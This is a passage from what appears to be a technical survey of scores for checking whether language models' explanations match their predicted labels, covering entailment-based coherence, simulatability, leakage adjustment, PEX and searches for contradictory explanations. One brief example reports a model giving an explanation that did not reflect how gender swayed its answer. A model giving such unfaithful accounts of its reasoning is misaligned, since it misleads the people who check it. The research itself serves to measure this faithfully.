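The classifier's accuracy on human explanations also suggests how reliable a judge could be. Its accuracy on e-SNLI was 97.67%, so it could serve as a judge there with little correction. Accuracy fell to 68.63% on CoS-E v1.11, partly because the explanations make little sense without their questions. A judge for that kind of data needs the input, so it also needs the input-only control.

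### Coherence scores from entailment models

Natural language inference models offer a way to skip the training of a judge, because they can compare an explanation with a claim directly. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, introduced the PubHealth dataset along with three properties that such a model can check. For a claim C and an explanation with sentences e₁ to eₙ, they are:

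- **Strong global coherence:** every sentence eᵢ entails C.
- **Weak global coherence:** no sentence eᵢ entails the negation of C.
- **Local coherence:** no sentence eᵢ entails the negation of another sentence eⱼ.

A good explanation of why a claim is false has to contradict the claim, so it would fail both global tests. Kotonya and Toni therefore treat the relation as neutral if the dataset's label is "false" and the explanation contradicts the claim. They leave the relation unchanged if the explanation entails the false claim, because they can't verify that the entailment is related to the claim's veracity.

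Under this exception, no explanation of a false claim can fail the weak test, because the only way to fail is to contradict the claim, which the exception allows. Strong coherence is worse for testing whether an explanation agrees with its label. An explanation of a false claim passes only if every sentence supports the claim, which is the fault such a test should catch. The exception also depends on the dataset's label, and none of the three properties uses the model's predicted label. Kotonya and Toni list the compatibility of explanations with predicted labels as future work.

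Kotonya and Toni tested how well entailment models measure these properties by having five people assess 25 claims, each with a journalist's explanation and two generated ones. For the journalists' explanations, the human scores were 76.8% for strong coherence, 98.4% for weak coherence and 65.6% for local coherence. Three entailment models, run on the whole test set, produced scores of 1% to 9% for strong coherence, 76% to 88% for weak and 52% to 55% for local. Kotonya and Toni conclude that the models approximate weak and local coherence reliably but strong coherence poorly. *RU22Fact* (2024), which applied the same properties to claims about the war between Russia and Ukraine, came to the same conclusion.

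The entailment models' scores look less reliable for ranking two systems. Kotonya and Toni compared a generator trained on general fact-checks with one trained on health claims. On weak coherence, annotators scored the general one 12 points higher, while all three entailment models scored the two within a point of each other. On local coherence, the gap between the generators was about one point in the annotators' scores and 12 to 13 points in the models' scores. The sample of 25 claims is too small to settle whether the annotators or the models are right, and Kotonya and Toni call for a larger study. Still, builders shouldn't rely on the entailment models' scores alone to judge whether a new version of a model is better.

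The score also depends heavily on the choice of entailment model. In *Tell Me Why*, Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues (2024) tested several large language models on PubHealth and scored the explanations with four entailment models. For one set of explanations from Vicuna-13B, a small open model, local coherence ranged from 6.7% to 43.5% depending only on the entailment model used.

Local coherence also penalises longer explanations. A five-sentence explanation has ten pairs of sentences, and an eight-sentence one has 28. If an entailment model wrongly flags 2% of pairs, about 18% of flawless five-sentence explanations fail, and about 43% of flawless eight-sentence ones. In Zarharan and colleagues' experiments, explanations averaged 94 words when the model also had to predict the verdict and 123 words when the prompt supplied the verdict. That difference alone could make the joint setting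 look more coherent.

Across their experiments, Zarharan and colleagues found only weak correlations between the automatic metrics and human ratings. In their human evaluation, annotators also did the judge's task, reading an explanation and choosing the verdict it suggested. They agreed with each other more than 82% of the time, so even a human judge's answers need some correction. The study scored their choices against the correct verdict, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did. Comparing the same choices with the predicted verdict would have tested whether the explanation agreed with the label. The study also found that an explanation can do well on this task by restating the claim or its negation. One example of this label leakage reads, in full, "The Amber Alert program was not shut down during the government shutdown."

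### An entailment score that uses the predicted label

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct measure. It introduces CLUE, a system that prompts a language model to give a verdict and then explain what makes it uncertain. CLUE first finds passages in the claim and evidence that agree or conflict with each other, and includes them in the prompt. One version also steers the model's attention towards those passages.

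To score agreement, Sun and colleagues turn the predicted label into a sentence, such as "The claim is refuted by the evidence." An off-the-shelf entailment model then predicts whether the explanation entails this sentence. The *label-explanation entailment* score is the share of outputs for which the model predicts entailment. Three open models with 9 to 14 billion parameters, tested on 600 claims from each of two datasets, scored between 0.53 and 0.74 with an ordinary prompt and between 0.61 and 0.85 with CLUE.

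Subtracting these scores from one does not give a mismatch rate, because an explanation that fails to entail the label sentence may be neutral rather than contradictory. Neutral results are likely here because the explanations are about uncertainty and often describe evidence on both sides.

The label sentence also doesn't contain the claim. For example, E-BART's explanation that Janet Leigh wrote four books, two of them novels, refutes the claim that she was incapable of writing, but an entailment model can't determine that without the claim's text. An explanation that only states that the evidence refutes the claim would pass more easily. The score may therefore favor wording that names the verdict, and CLUE's prompts, which label passages as agreeing or disagreeing, could encourage such wording. Adding the claim's text to the premise would be a simple improvement.

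Sun and colleagues also measured how faithfully the explanations reflected the model's uncertainty. They inserted random words into the input and checked whether the explanations were more likely to mention the words that changed the uncertainty most. For Gemma-2-9B on health claims, the first version of CLUE raised label-explanation entailment from 0.66 to 0.82, but the faithfulness correlation only moved from −0.105 to 0.007, which is practically zero. Explanations can therefore score high on agreement with their labels and still carry almost no information about what influenced the model.

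### TrendFact's consistency score

Some scores with "consistency" in their name measure mostly correctness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TrendFact*, present a benchmark of 7,643 Chinese claims, each with a human-written explanation. Their Explanation Consistency Score (ECS) uses a language model, GPT-4o in their experiments, to compare the generated explanation with the human one. Each output gets a level from 1 to 5, divided by 5:

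| Predicted label | Generated explanation compared with the human one | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Fully different | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Consistent | 0.4 |
| Correct | Different | 0.6 |
| Correct | Partly consistent | 0.8 |
| Correct | Fully consistent | 1.0 |

When the predicted label is wrong, this scale usually gives a higher score to an explanation that contradicts the label than to one that supports it. An explanation consistent with the human one normally supports the correct label, so it contradicts the wrong prediction, and the pair scores 0.4. A wrong label with an explanation that supports it would usually score 0.2. This is reasonable for giving partial credit to a correct explanation, but it makes ECS unsuitable for finding mismatches between labels and explanations.

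Zhang and colleagues report an ECS of 0.779 for Qwen-72B, 0.862 for GPT-4o, 0.899 for o1-preview and 0.912 for DeepSeek-R1. These scores are hard to reconcile with the models' reported accuracies. A wrong label can score at most 0.4 and a correct one at most 1.0, so a model's average can't exceed 0.4 + 0.6 × accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 77.92%, so its ECS should be at most 0.868. The scores for GPT-4o and o1-preview are also above their limits. Either the scores and accuracies come from different runs, or the scoring model didn't follow the scale.

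Zhang and colleagues also build ECS into an index that weights each claim by its social influence. A correct verdict adds the claim's influence multiplied by its ECS. Refuting a true claim subtracts twice its influence, refuting an unverifiable claim subtracts its influence once, and other errors count as zero. Explanations of wrong verdicts don't affect the index, so it can't distinguish explanations that justify a model's errors from explanations that reveal them.

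### Mismatch rates in current systems

Few direct mismatch rates are available for fact-checkers built on recent language models, and CLUE's entailment scores are the nearest substitute. The self-contradiction category in *CANDY* doesn't separate conflicts between verdict and explanation from conflicts within the explanation. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses an entailment model to compare two rationales from the same LLM, one written assuming the claim is true and the other assuming it is false. The less the rationales contradict each other, the higher the consistency score. The score is used to estimate the LLM's confidence, and the comparison doesn't involve the predicted verdict.

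Research on related tasks has better procedures. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tests models that decide whether a program meets its requirements and give a reason. GPT-4o then labels each pair of verdict and reason as consistent, contradictory or unclear, with instructions to ignore whether the code is correct. It also records the direction of each contradiction, for example a "no" verdict whose reason argues that the code complies. The procedure would transfer easily to claims. The "unclear" category is especially useful, because a judge limited to the task's own labels has to choose one even when the explanation is empty.

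*SMARTER* (2025) applied a similar check to models that detect toxic text and explain their labels. GPT-4o-mini classified more than 96% of the explanations as entailing the predicted label. One author independently annotated 150 random outputs and agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o-mini (Cohen's κ of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But if fewer than 4% of explanations are mismatched, a random sample of 150 would contain about six mismatches at most. The annotation therefore confirms that GPT-4o-mini correctly accepts explanations that fit, but it includes too few mismatches to show how many GPT-4o-mini would miss.

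A better check would include more mismatches. People could review every output that the judge flags, along with a random sample of the rest. They could also create mismatches by attaching a different label to an explanation that clearly supports the original one, then count how many the judge flags. These mismatches are easy to make, but they are more obvious than the one in the output about The Millers, where half of the explanation supports the label and the other half contradicts it.

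## Scoring how much an explanation helps to predict the label

A judge model may match the tested model's label just by guessing from the claim. *Simulatability* removes this effect by measuring only what the explanation adds. A simulator, which can be a person or another model, tries to predict the tested model's label from the input alone, and then from the input and the explanation together. The score is the difference in accuracy:

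simulatability = accuracy(ŷ|x, e) − accuracy(ŷ|x)

Here x is the input, e is the explanation, and ŷ is the label the model predicted, whether or not it is correct. On a single example, the score is 1 if the explanation changes the simulator's guess from another label to ŷ, −1 if it changes the guess from ŷ to another label, and 0 otherwise. The output about The Millers would probably score −1, because a simulator that reads the evidence should predict "Supports", as the model did, but the explanation gives it a reason to switch to "Not enough info".

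Wiegreffe and colleagues used a variant in which the simulator predicts the correct label instead. Human explanations raised its accuracy by 7.8 points on e-SNLI and 21.3 points on CoS-E v1.0, while the joint model's explanations lowered it by 0.9 and 6.2 points. These drops may partly reflect the joint model's labelling errors, because a score based on correct labels also penalises explanations that fit a wrong prediction.

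### Adjusting for label leakage

Accuracy can also rise because the explanation simply gives the label away. To control for this, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, also have the simulator predict the label from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is the plain average of the gains in the two groups, however many explanations each group contains:

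LAS = ½ (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 don't leak and lower it by 10 points. The raw gain is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22 points, but the adjusted score is (30 − 10)/2 = 10 points. The adjusted score is lower because it weights the two groups equally, so each non-leaking explanation counts four times as much as a leaking one.

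This weighting becomes extreme when nearly all explanations leak. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. At 97%, each non-leaking explanation counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one, so a few unusual cases can change the score. Anyone who uses LAS should therefore also report each group's size and gain. In the worked case, a very different model could also score 10 if both groups gained 10 points.

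An explanation can leak the label, in the sense measured here, and still give a real reason. For a premise about a girl and a hypothesis about a boy, one of the tested models explained that "A girl is not a boy". This counts as leaking because the simulator could predict the label from the explanation alone. Hase and colleagues stress that leaking doesn't make an explanation bad, but their test can't distinguish a good self-contained reason from a template such as "[premise] is a rephrasing of [hypothesis]".

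The simulator's training also affects the score. Hase and colleagues trained a T5 simulator to predict the tested model's labels, randomly hiding either the input or the explanation. Without this step, the simulator relied too heavily on explanations and predicted labels from the input alone less accurately than a model trained only on inputs. A low input-only baseline makes explanations look more useful than they are.

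### What the adjusted score shows about joint training

Hase and colleagues compared two joint models with two systems built from separate models. Each joint model is a single T5 model trained both to label and to explain, but only one of them conditions its explanations on its label. The table gives LAS with its 95% margin of error, and the simulator's accuracy when given both the input and the explanation.

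| Source of the explanations | LAS, e-SNLI | Accuracy, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E | Accuracy, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 98.4% | 14.7 ± 3.8 | 90.1% |
| Joint model, explanation sees the label | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 99.97% | −1.3 ± 4.0 | 92.3% |
| Joint model, explanation doesn't see the label | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 93.7% | −7.1 ± 3.6 | 81.1% |
| Separate models, one explanation per label | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 99.8% | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 88.5% |
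| Separate models, explanation first | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 93.9% | 3.8 ± 1.8 | 82.2% |

As measured by LAS, shared parameters alone did little to make the explanations informative about the label, and access to the label mattered more. The joint model that generates explanations without access to the label had the lowest LAS on both datasets, because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. The model with the highest scores shares no parameters between its generator and its classifier, but it writes each explanation for a particular label, as NILE does.

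The accuracy column shows why the adjustment is needed. For the joint model that sees its label, the simulator predicted the label in 99.97% of e-SNLI cases, so the model would score almost perfectly on an ordinary agreement test. But its LAS was only about 4, with a margin of error nearly as large.

The exact scores are unstable. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with two other random seeds, the −15.8 in the table became −5.6 and −4.7. That model still scored lowest each time, so its last place is more reliable than the size of the gap. A LAS value also depends on the simulator. Replacing T5 with RoBERTa, another pretrained model, lowered the score for human explanations on e-SNLI from 4.3 to −1.1.

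Three of the researchers also acted as the simulator on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with the model's (0.53), but their scores for individual examples correlated at only 0.29. They judged that 87 of the 214 explanations the model classified as non-leaking did leak. These errors matter because the non-leaking group accounts for half of the final score.

Crowd workers rated explanations from both datasets, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked its label. The ratings had no clear relation to the adjusted gain, so asking people which explanations they prefer would not solve the problem.

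### The label as the best possible explanation

If the choice of simulator can change the result this much, the scores themselves need testing. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, propose three axioms for any score of consistency between a label and its explanation:

1. The highest score should go to an "explanation" that consists of the predicted label itself.
2. The score should stay nearly the same if the wording of this explanation changes but its meaning doesn't, and should change a lot if another label replaces it.
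3. The score for the label as its own explanation should not depend on how accurate the tested model is.

They applied the axioms to four versions of simulatability, which differ in which simulator they use and how it was trained. The simulators start from a pretrained model in three versions and from random parameters in the fourth, which Chan and colleagues introduce. The table shows the results when the explanation was just the predicted label.

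| Simulator | Score, e-SNLI | Score, CoS-E v1.0 | Change when another label replaces it, e-SNLI | Gap between correct and incorrect predictions, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model itself | −7.3 | −34.4 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| Pretrained, learns correct labels | −1.7 | 17.9 | 40.5 | 20.2 |
| Pretrained, learns predicted labels | 9.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 | 33.0 |
| Not pretrained, learns predicted labels | 54.8 | 23.8 | 40.8 | 1.9 |

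The tested model can't usefully simulate itself, because it always predicts its own label from the input, so the explanation can't improve the prediction. Pretrained simulators have a milder form of this problem. On e-SNLI they can predict most labels from the sentences alone, so even an explanation that states the label outright adds only 9.1 points. A simulator without pretraining can predict far fewer labels this way, so such an explanation adds 54.8 points.

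The last column shows that comparing two models by this score can be misleading. A pretrained simulator tends to guess the correct label from the input, so an explanation helps it little when the tested model is right and much more when the tested model is wrong. A model that makes more mistakes can therefore seem to have better explanations. Developers can check for this by scoring correct and incorrect predictions separately, or by comparing models on examples where they predict the same label.

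Chan and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes the score less clear. Their version satisfied the first and third axioms best, beating the strongest alternative by about 42% and 43% on combined measures, while the pretrained simulator that learns correct labels did best on the second. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still follows the approach of Hase and colleagues, in which the simulator has the same architecture as the tested model and is trained on that model's predictions.

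Removing the pretraining seriously weakens the simulator, because it then has to learn English from the task's training data. CoS-E has three answer options and only a few thousand training examples, so such a simulator probably does little better than chance from the question alone. If so, a gain of 23.8 points means it predicted the label correctly only about 57% of the time when the explanation was the label itself. It seems unlikely that such a simulator could follow an actual reason.

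A small study with people raises the same doubt. Five annotators acted as simulators on 50 CoS-E questions. The text was either in plain English or, to imitate a lack of pretraining, had every letter shifted by one place, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". With the label as the explanation, the score rose from 51.6 in plain English to 71.6 in code. People who can't read the coded text can still match a label to an answer, but they can't follow an argument. The method that best satisfies the first axiom is therefore good for recognising labels but poorly suited to judging reasons.

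The argument for the first axiom is sensible. Nobody knows what score an arbitrary explanation deserves, but a label is certainly consistent with itself, so it can be used to check a score. A score that can't detect this connection is unlikely to detect a subtler one.

The axiom is absurd as a standard for explanations, though, because a model that predicts "entailment" and gives "entailment" as its explanation would get the highest possible score without explaining anything. LAS is designed to prevent this, but it can't score a model whose explanations all leak the label, because the non-leaking group is then empty and its average is undefined. Chan and colleagues suggest combining their simulator with LAS, but then their first axiom couldn't be tested in its present form.

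Chan and colleagues accept the main objection, that the label gives very little information about a model's reasoning even though it maximises consistency. They also point out that the simulator has to differ from the tested model, yet the score is informative about faithfulness only if the two reason in similar ways. They conclude that future work should move beyond scores of this kind.

### Large language models as simulators

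Large language models make simulation cheaper, but they have even more prior knowledge of the task. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on text classification. Each simulator was given some of a classifier's predictions with explanations, then predicted the classifier's labels for new texts without explanations. The explanations were written reasons, importance scores for individual words, or descriptions of concepts inside the classifier.

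Simulators that saw only the task and the class names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The researchers had chosen the new texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so always giving the correct label would have scored 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations produced only small gains for three of the four simulators, and the pattern reversed for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains were clearest on emotion labels that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

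One remedy is to replace the class names with "Class 0", "Class 1" and so on, so that the simulator can't solve the task directly. Poché and colleagues tried this and added a baseline whose "explanation" just names the original class, such as "surgeon" for Class 0. This baseline beat every other concept-based method they tested. The situation is nearly the one in Chan and colleagues' first axiom, but here the baseline's success counts as a failure of the score.

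Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of baseline, using several simulators, and testing on more of the model's errors. For a joint model, the simplest baseline is to give the simulator the model's predicted label instead of the explanation. If the generated explanations score about the same as this baseline, the result provides no evidence that their reasons helped.

Another way to prevent leakage is to tell the simulator the label from the start. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show the simulator a question and the tested model's answer, then ask how the model will answer a similar question. It makes this prediction with and without the explanation of the original answer. Since it already knows that answer, an explanation that only repeats it adds nothing. They then divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

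normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the normalised gain is one third, because the explanation corrected a third of the errors. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 recent models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The normalised gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is some evidence that the explanations contain information about the model that an outside observer lacks.

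Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five simulators. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve. The original explanation fully agreed with its answer, so a judge model would have found no fault with it.

This test applies easily to claim verification, where many claims can be made about the same evidence. But the paired claims must be closely related. Otherwise, the simulator has to guess what else the model knows, and the explanation of one claim may have no bearing on the other. *Simulatability* originally meant prediction by people, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both people and language models before and after they see explanations.

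### Whether the explanation persuades its own model

The PEX score, short for prediction-explanation consistency, uses the tested model's own probabilities and so needs no outside simulator. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, define it for tasks with two labels as the change in the log-odds of the predicted label after the model reads the explanation:

PEX = log [p(y|x, e) / p(not y|x, e)] − log [p(y|x) / p(not y|x)]

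The score is positive if the explanation makes the model more confident in its label and negative if it makes the model less confident. By Bayes' rule, the score also compares how likely the model would be to write this explanation for its label and for the other one. The score can therefore help detect explanations that fit both labels. In one example from Zhao and Daumé, GPT-4 gave essentially the same reason for calling a hotel review truthful and for calling it deceptive, which was that the review used a lot of positive language. That reason does not favour either label, so its score should be close to zero.

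Zhao and Daumé tested PEX on opinion-spam detection, the task of classifying reviews as truthful or deceptive. They used 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 2,000 product reviews from Amazon. Three open models, Mistral (7 billion parameters), Llama-2 (13 billion) and Yi-1.5 (9 billion), performed poorly at first, so the researchers fine-tuned them on the labels, which raised their F1 scores to about 94% and 93% on the two datasets. They then prompted each model to explain its predictions and included one example explanation written by GPT-4.

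The share of explanations with a score below zero was 85.6% for Mistral, 75.4% for Llama-2 and 61.7% for Yi-1.5. Zhao and Daumé call these explanations inconsistent and those scoring above 2 consistent. They also use PEX to select explanations for further training.

A score below zero means that the explanation made the model less confident in its label, but the model may still favour that label over the other. Suppose a model gives its label a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.8 after it reads its explanation. The score is log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.9/0.1), or about −0.81. The explanation counts as inconsistent, although the model still favours its label by four to one. The next table shows that the label can have an even higher probability after the explanation when the score is much lower.

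| Probability before | Probability after | PEX | Which label does the model now favour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.81 | The same one |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | −2.31 | The same one |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | −4.62 | The same one |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.61 | The other one |

This matters for fine-tuned models because they are often extremely confident. If a model starts with a probability of 0.999 for its label, the explanation has to raise it to about 0.99986 to pass the threshold of 2. Mistral's average score on the hotel reviews was strongly negative, at −5.6, but the model would still favour its original label after an explanation with that score if it started above 0.9963. Without the starting probabilities, we can't tell from the score how often the explanations changed the model's preference.

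The headline figure of 62% to 86% is therefore an upper limit on how often an explanation pushed the probability of the model's predicted label below 0.5, not a mismatch rate. That probability starts at 0.5 or more, so it can only fall below 0.5 if the score is negative. The actual rate could be close to this limit or far below it. Zhao and Daumé's procedure already computes the label's probability given the explanation, so the share of explanations that leave it below 0.5 would be easy to report alongside PEX.

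A faithful explanation may also have a score near zero. Suppose a model labels a review truthful because it mentions the size of the room, and the explanation accurately cites that detail. The model has already used this evidence, so adding the explanation to the input should barely raise its confidence. The extra text could even lower its confidence, because it was fine-tuned to predict labels from reviews without an "analysis" attached. Scoring some irrelevant or neutral explanations would show how much of any drop comes from this change in format.

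The prompt may have affected the explanations too. Zhao and Daumé discuss an explanation from Mistral that called a review truthful partly because it mentioned another hotel. They suggest that the explanation scored only −2.7 because the model often associates this feature with deceptive reviews. But the example explanation in the prompt gives the same reason in nearly the same words, so Mistral may have copied it. None of these models had learned to explain its labels during fine-tuning, so their scores are weak evidence of how well joint training would work.

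Zhao and Daumé also computed PEX with three prompts and compared the rankings of the explanations using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The 90% intervals ranged from 0.21–0.33 for one pair of prompts with Mistral to 0.52–0.60 for one pair with Llama-2. Zhao and Daumé describe the scores as relatively robust, but at 0.27, the midpoint of the lowest interval, two prompts give the same order for a pair of explanations only about 64% of the time. At 0.56, the midpoint of the highest, the figure is about 78%. This may be enough for comparing averages over many examples, but it is weak support for accepting or rejecting a single explanation. Rank correlations also can't show whether the share of scores below zero is stable, because a prompt that lowered every score by 3 points could change that share without changing the order.

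Zhao and Daumé also found that explanations with low PEX scores can still be informative. They trained student models to imitate each fine-tuned model from 10 or 20 examples, with or without its explanations. The students saw no explanations at test time, so the explanations couldn't leak the labels. On the hotel reviews, Mistral's explanations had the lowest average PEX but helped the most, raising its student's F1 from 55.5 to 66.2. Yi-1.5's had the highest average PEX and raised its student's F1 from 63.0 to 66.0. Most of Mistral's gain came from the runs with only 10 examples, so the comparison is fragile, but it suggests that PEX and simulatability measure different things.

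### Choosing a score

A builder should choose the score by the question that needs an answer, and report the figures that make it interpretable.

| Question | Score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation support the predicted label? | Agreement according to a judge model | The judge's error rate, and its result without the explanation |
| Does the explanation help an observer predict the label? | Simulatability | Accuracy from the input alone, and the score when the label replaces the explanation |
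| Does it still help when it doesn't give the label away? | The gain among non-leaking explanations | The size of that group, and results for several simulators |
| Does it help predict the model's answers to similar inputs? | Normalised gain on related inputs | How the pairs were chosen, and how many explanations misled every simulator |
| Does it make the model more confident in its own label? | PEX | The probabilities before and after, and results for several prompts |

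## Searching for explanations that contradict each other

Comparing random pairs of explanations rarely reveals a contradiction, since most explanations are about different things. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu and colleagues instead start from one of the model's explanations, write statements that would contradict it, and look for an input that makes the model output one of those statements.

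### The search, step by step

The search splits each input into a context, which stays fixed, and a variable part, which it may replace. In natural language inference, the premise is the context and the hypothesis is the variable part. The premise has to stay fixed because many explanations refer to it. "The man is a prisoner" and "The man is not a prisoner" don't contradict each other if they are about different men.

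In one published example, the premise is "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair" and the hypothesis is "A guy is outside in the snow". The model predicted entailment and explained that "Snowboarding is done outside". The search then takes four steps:

1. It writes statements that contradict the explanation. One rule deletes "not" from explanations that contain it. Another uses templates that Camburu and colleagues collected for each label. "Snowboarding is done outside" fits the entailment template "X is Y". Putting the same X and Y into the templates for the other two labels gives "snowboarding is not done outside", "snowboarding is not necessarily done outside" and several more.
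2. For each statement, a second network called the *reverse explainer* proposes a hypothesis. It takes a premise and an explanation and generates a hypothesis that they might belong to. For "snowboarding is not done outside", it proposed "The guy is outside".
3. The tested model receives the original premise with the new hypothesis. In this case it predicted contradiction and explained that "Snowboarding is not done outside".
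4. The search looks for this new explanation, word for word, in the list from the first step. If it is there, the search records a contradiction.

Camburu and colleagues trained the reverse explainer on the same data as the tested model, with the same architecture. It reproduced the original hypothesis exactly for 32.78% of test items. This is good enough, because many hypotheses fit the same explanation and the third step tries each proposal on the model anyway. The templates often produce bad grammar, such as "snowboarding is the opposite of done outside", but this does little harm. The reverse explainer was trained on hypotheses written by people, so it tends to propose sensible ones even for a garbled statement.

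The search misses some contradictions because its last step requires an exact match. If the model had explained that snowboarding is an indoor sport, the search would have recorded nothing. The search can also record pairs that don't conflict, because it assumes that every statement on the list contradicts the original. One published pair is "A hockey player in helmet is playing hockey" and "A hockey player in helmet doesn't imply playing hockey". Both could be true, since the player may be playing hockey even though the helmet doesn't prove it.

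### What the search found

Starting from the 9,824 items in the test set, the search found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations. Many repeated the same two explanations with a different hypothesis, leaving 540 distinct pairs. Camburu and colleagues read 100 of these and judged 82% of the generated hypotheses to be realistic. Most of the unrealistic ones repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training". Applying the 82% rate to all 540 pairs gives about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.51% of the number of test items.

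That percentage is a rough estimate. The 82% comes from a sample of 100, so it has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, and the number of realistic pairs could be from about 400 to 480. The researchers don't report whether they checked that the two explanations in each pair conflict. The overall percentage is also the number of pairs divided by the number of test items, which isn't quite the share of items for which the search succeeded.

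Camburu and colleagues found no contradictions when they read the model's explanations without using a search. They read the explanations for the first 50 test items, then looked for conflicts among explanations on topics where the search had found some. For this second check, they read 20 of the 1,150 explanations that mention a woman, all 16 that mention snowboarding, and the only one that mentions a prisoner. They also tried some tricky hypotheses from an earlier study, which the model handled well. It generated "Not all birds are a swan" when the premise was about a bird, and "A swan is a bird" when the premise was about a swan.

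These samples are too small to show that the model is consistent. If one in ten of its explanations about snowboarding denied that people do it outside, about 18% of 16-explanation samples would still contain no such denial. But the result suggests that contradictions are uncommon in ordinary use, and probably less common than the 4.51% rate found by deliberate search.

The tested model should do well on label-explanation agreement because it generates the explanation first, and its label network reads only that explanation and is 96.83% accurate on human-written explanations. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), includes eight of the contradictory pairs, or 16 outputs. In 15 of them, the explanation supports the predicted label. The exception is "Two women and a man are three women", with the label neutral. A judge model checking label-explanation agreement would therefore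 pass nearly all of these outputs, although the search recorded all eight pairs as contradictory.

The predicted label also changes in all eight pairs. This is expected when the label depends only on the explanation, and Camburu and colleagues note that their search is, with high probability, also an attack on the label. However, we can learn little about joint training from this result, because the generator and the label network are trained separately and so the system isn't strictly a joint model.

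### A faster search

Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, ran the search on WT5-base, which is a joint model. It is a version of the label-first WT5 with 220 million parameters. They also replaced the templates, which took a lot of manual work for each dataset and missed many ways to contradict a sentence. Their search writes contradicting statements with three rules:

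- **Negation.** Remove "not" where the explanation contains it, and add it to simple sentences of the form "A is B" or "A has B".
- **Antonyms.** Replace one adjective or adverb with its opposite, so that "talented" becomes "untalented". The opposites come from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge.
- **Unrelated nouns.** If the last word is a noun, replace it with a noun that ConceptNet lists as distinct or opposite, such as "plant" for "human".

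The other steps are the same, with a reverse explainer built on T5. Two filters remove false alarms. One drops pairs in which both explanations are negative, because both can be true, as with "A dog is not a car" and "A dog is not a bike". The other blocks a few bad entries in ConceptNet, such as "man" as an antonym of "person". Jang and colleagues found these entries by reviewing 3,000 detected contradictions.

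They measure the result in two ways:

success rate = N / |D|

hit rate = |S| / |E|

D is the set of test items, and N is the number of items for which the search found at least one contradiction. E is the set of all contradicting statements the search created, and S is the subset that the model then generated. The table compares the two searches on WT5-base.

| Dataset | Search | Time | Success rate | Hits / statements written |
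|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Templates | 10 days | 2.19% | 384 / 24 million |
| e-SNLI | Three rules | 40 minutes | 12.88% | 1,494 / 88,000 |
| CoS-E | Templates | 2.5 days | 0.32% | 5 / 5 million |
| CoS-E | Three rules | 5 minutes | 0.95% | 13 / 11,000 |

On e-SNLI, both searches took roughly 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per statement. The new search is 360 times faster because it generates about nine statements per test item, while the templates produce more than 2,400. Most of the template statements must be sentences that no trained model would output. The three rules stay close to the model's wording, which also makes an exact match more likely.

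WT5-base produced a typical pair of contradictory explanations for a premise describing a man on a dirt bike. Given the hypothesis "A man is on a motorbike", the model predicted entailment and explained that "A dirt bike is a motorbike". Given "The man is riding a motorbike", it predicted contradiction and explained that "A dirt bike is not a motorbike".

Jang and colleagues adjusted the e-SNLI figures to account for unrealistic hypotheses. They read about 50 generated hypotheses per model, judged 80% to 84% of them natural, and scaled the counts down in proportion. A success rate of 12.88% therefore means that for about one test item in eight, the search found another natural hypothesis about the same premise for which WT5-base generated an explanation that contradicted its original one.

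### Comparing models

Jang and colleagues also ran the three-rule search on two systems that aren't strictly joint models. One was NILE, which has a separate generator for each label. The other was CAGE, an earlier question-answering system that passes a generated explanation to a separate classifier. The last column of the table shows how well human raters thought the explanations justified the answers. Three crowd workers rated each of 200 explanations per model from "no" (0) to "yes" (1).

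| Dataset | Model | Label accuracy | Success rate | Hit rate | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | WT5-base | 90.6% | 12.88% | 1.70% | 0.76 |
| e-SNLI | NILE | 90.7% | 3.13% | 2.27% | 0.80 |
| CoS-E | WT5-base | 65.1% | 0.95% | 0.12% | 0.55 |
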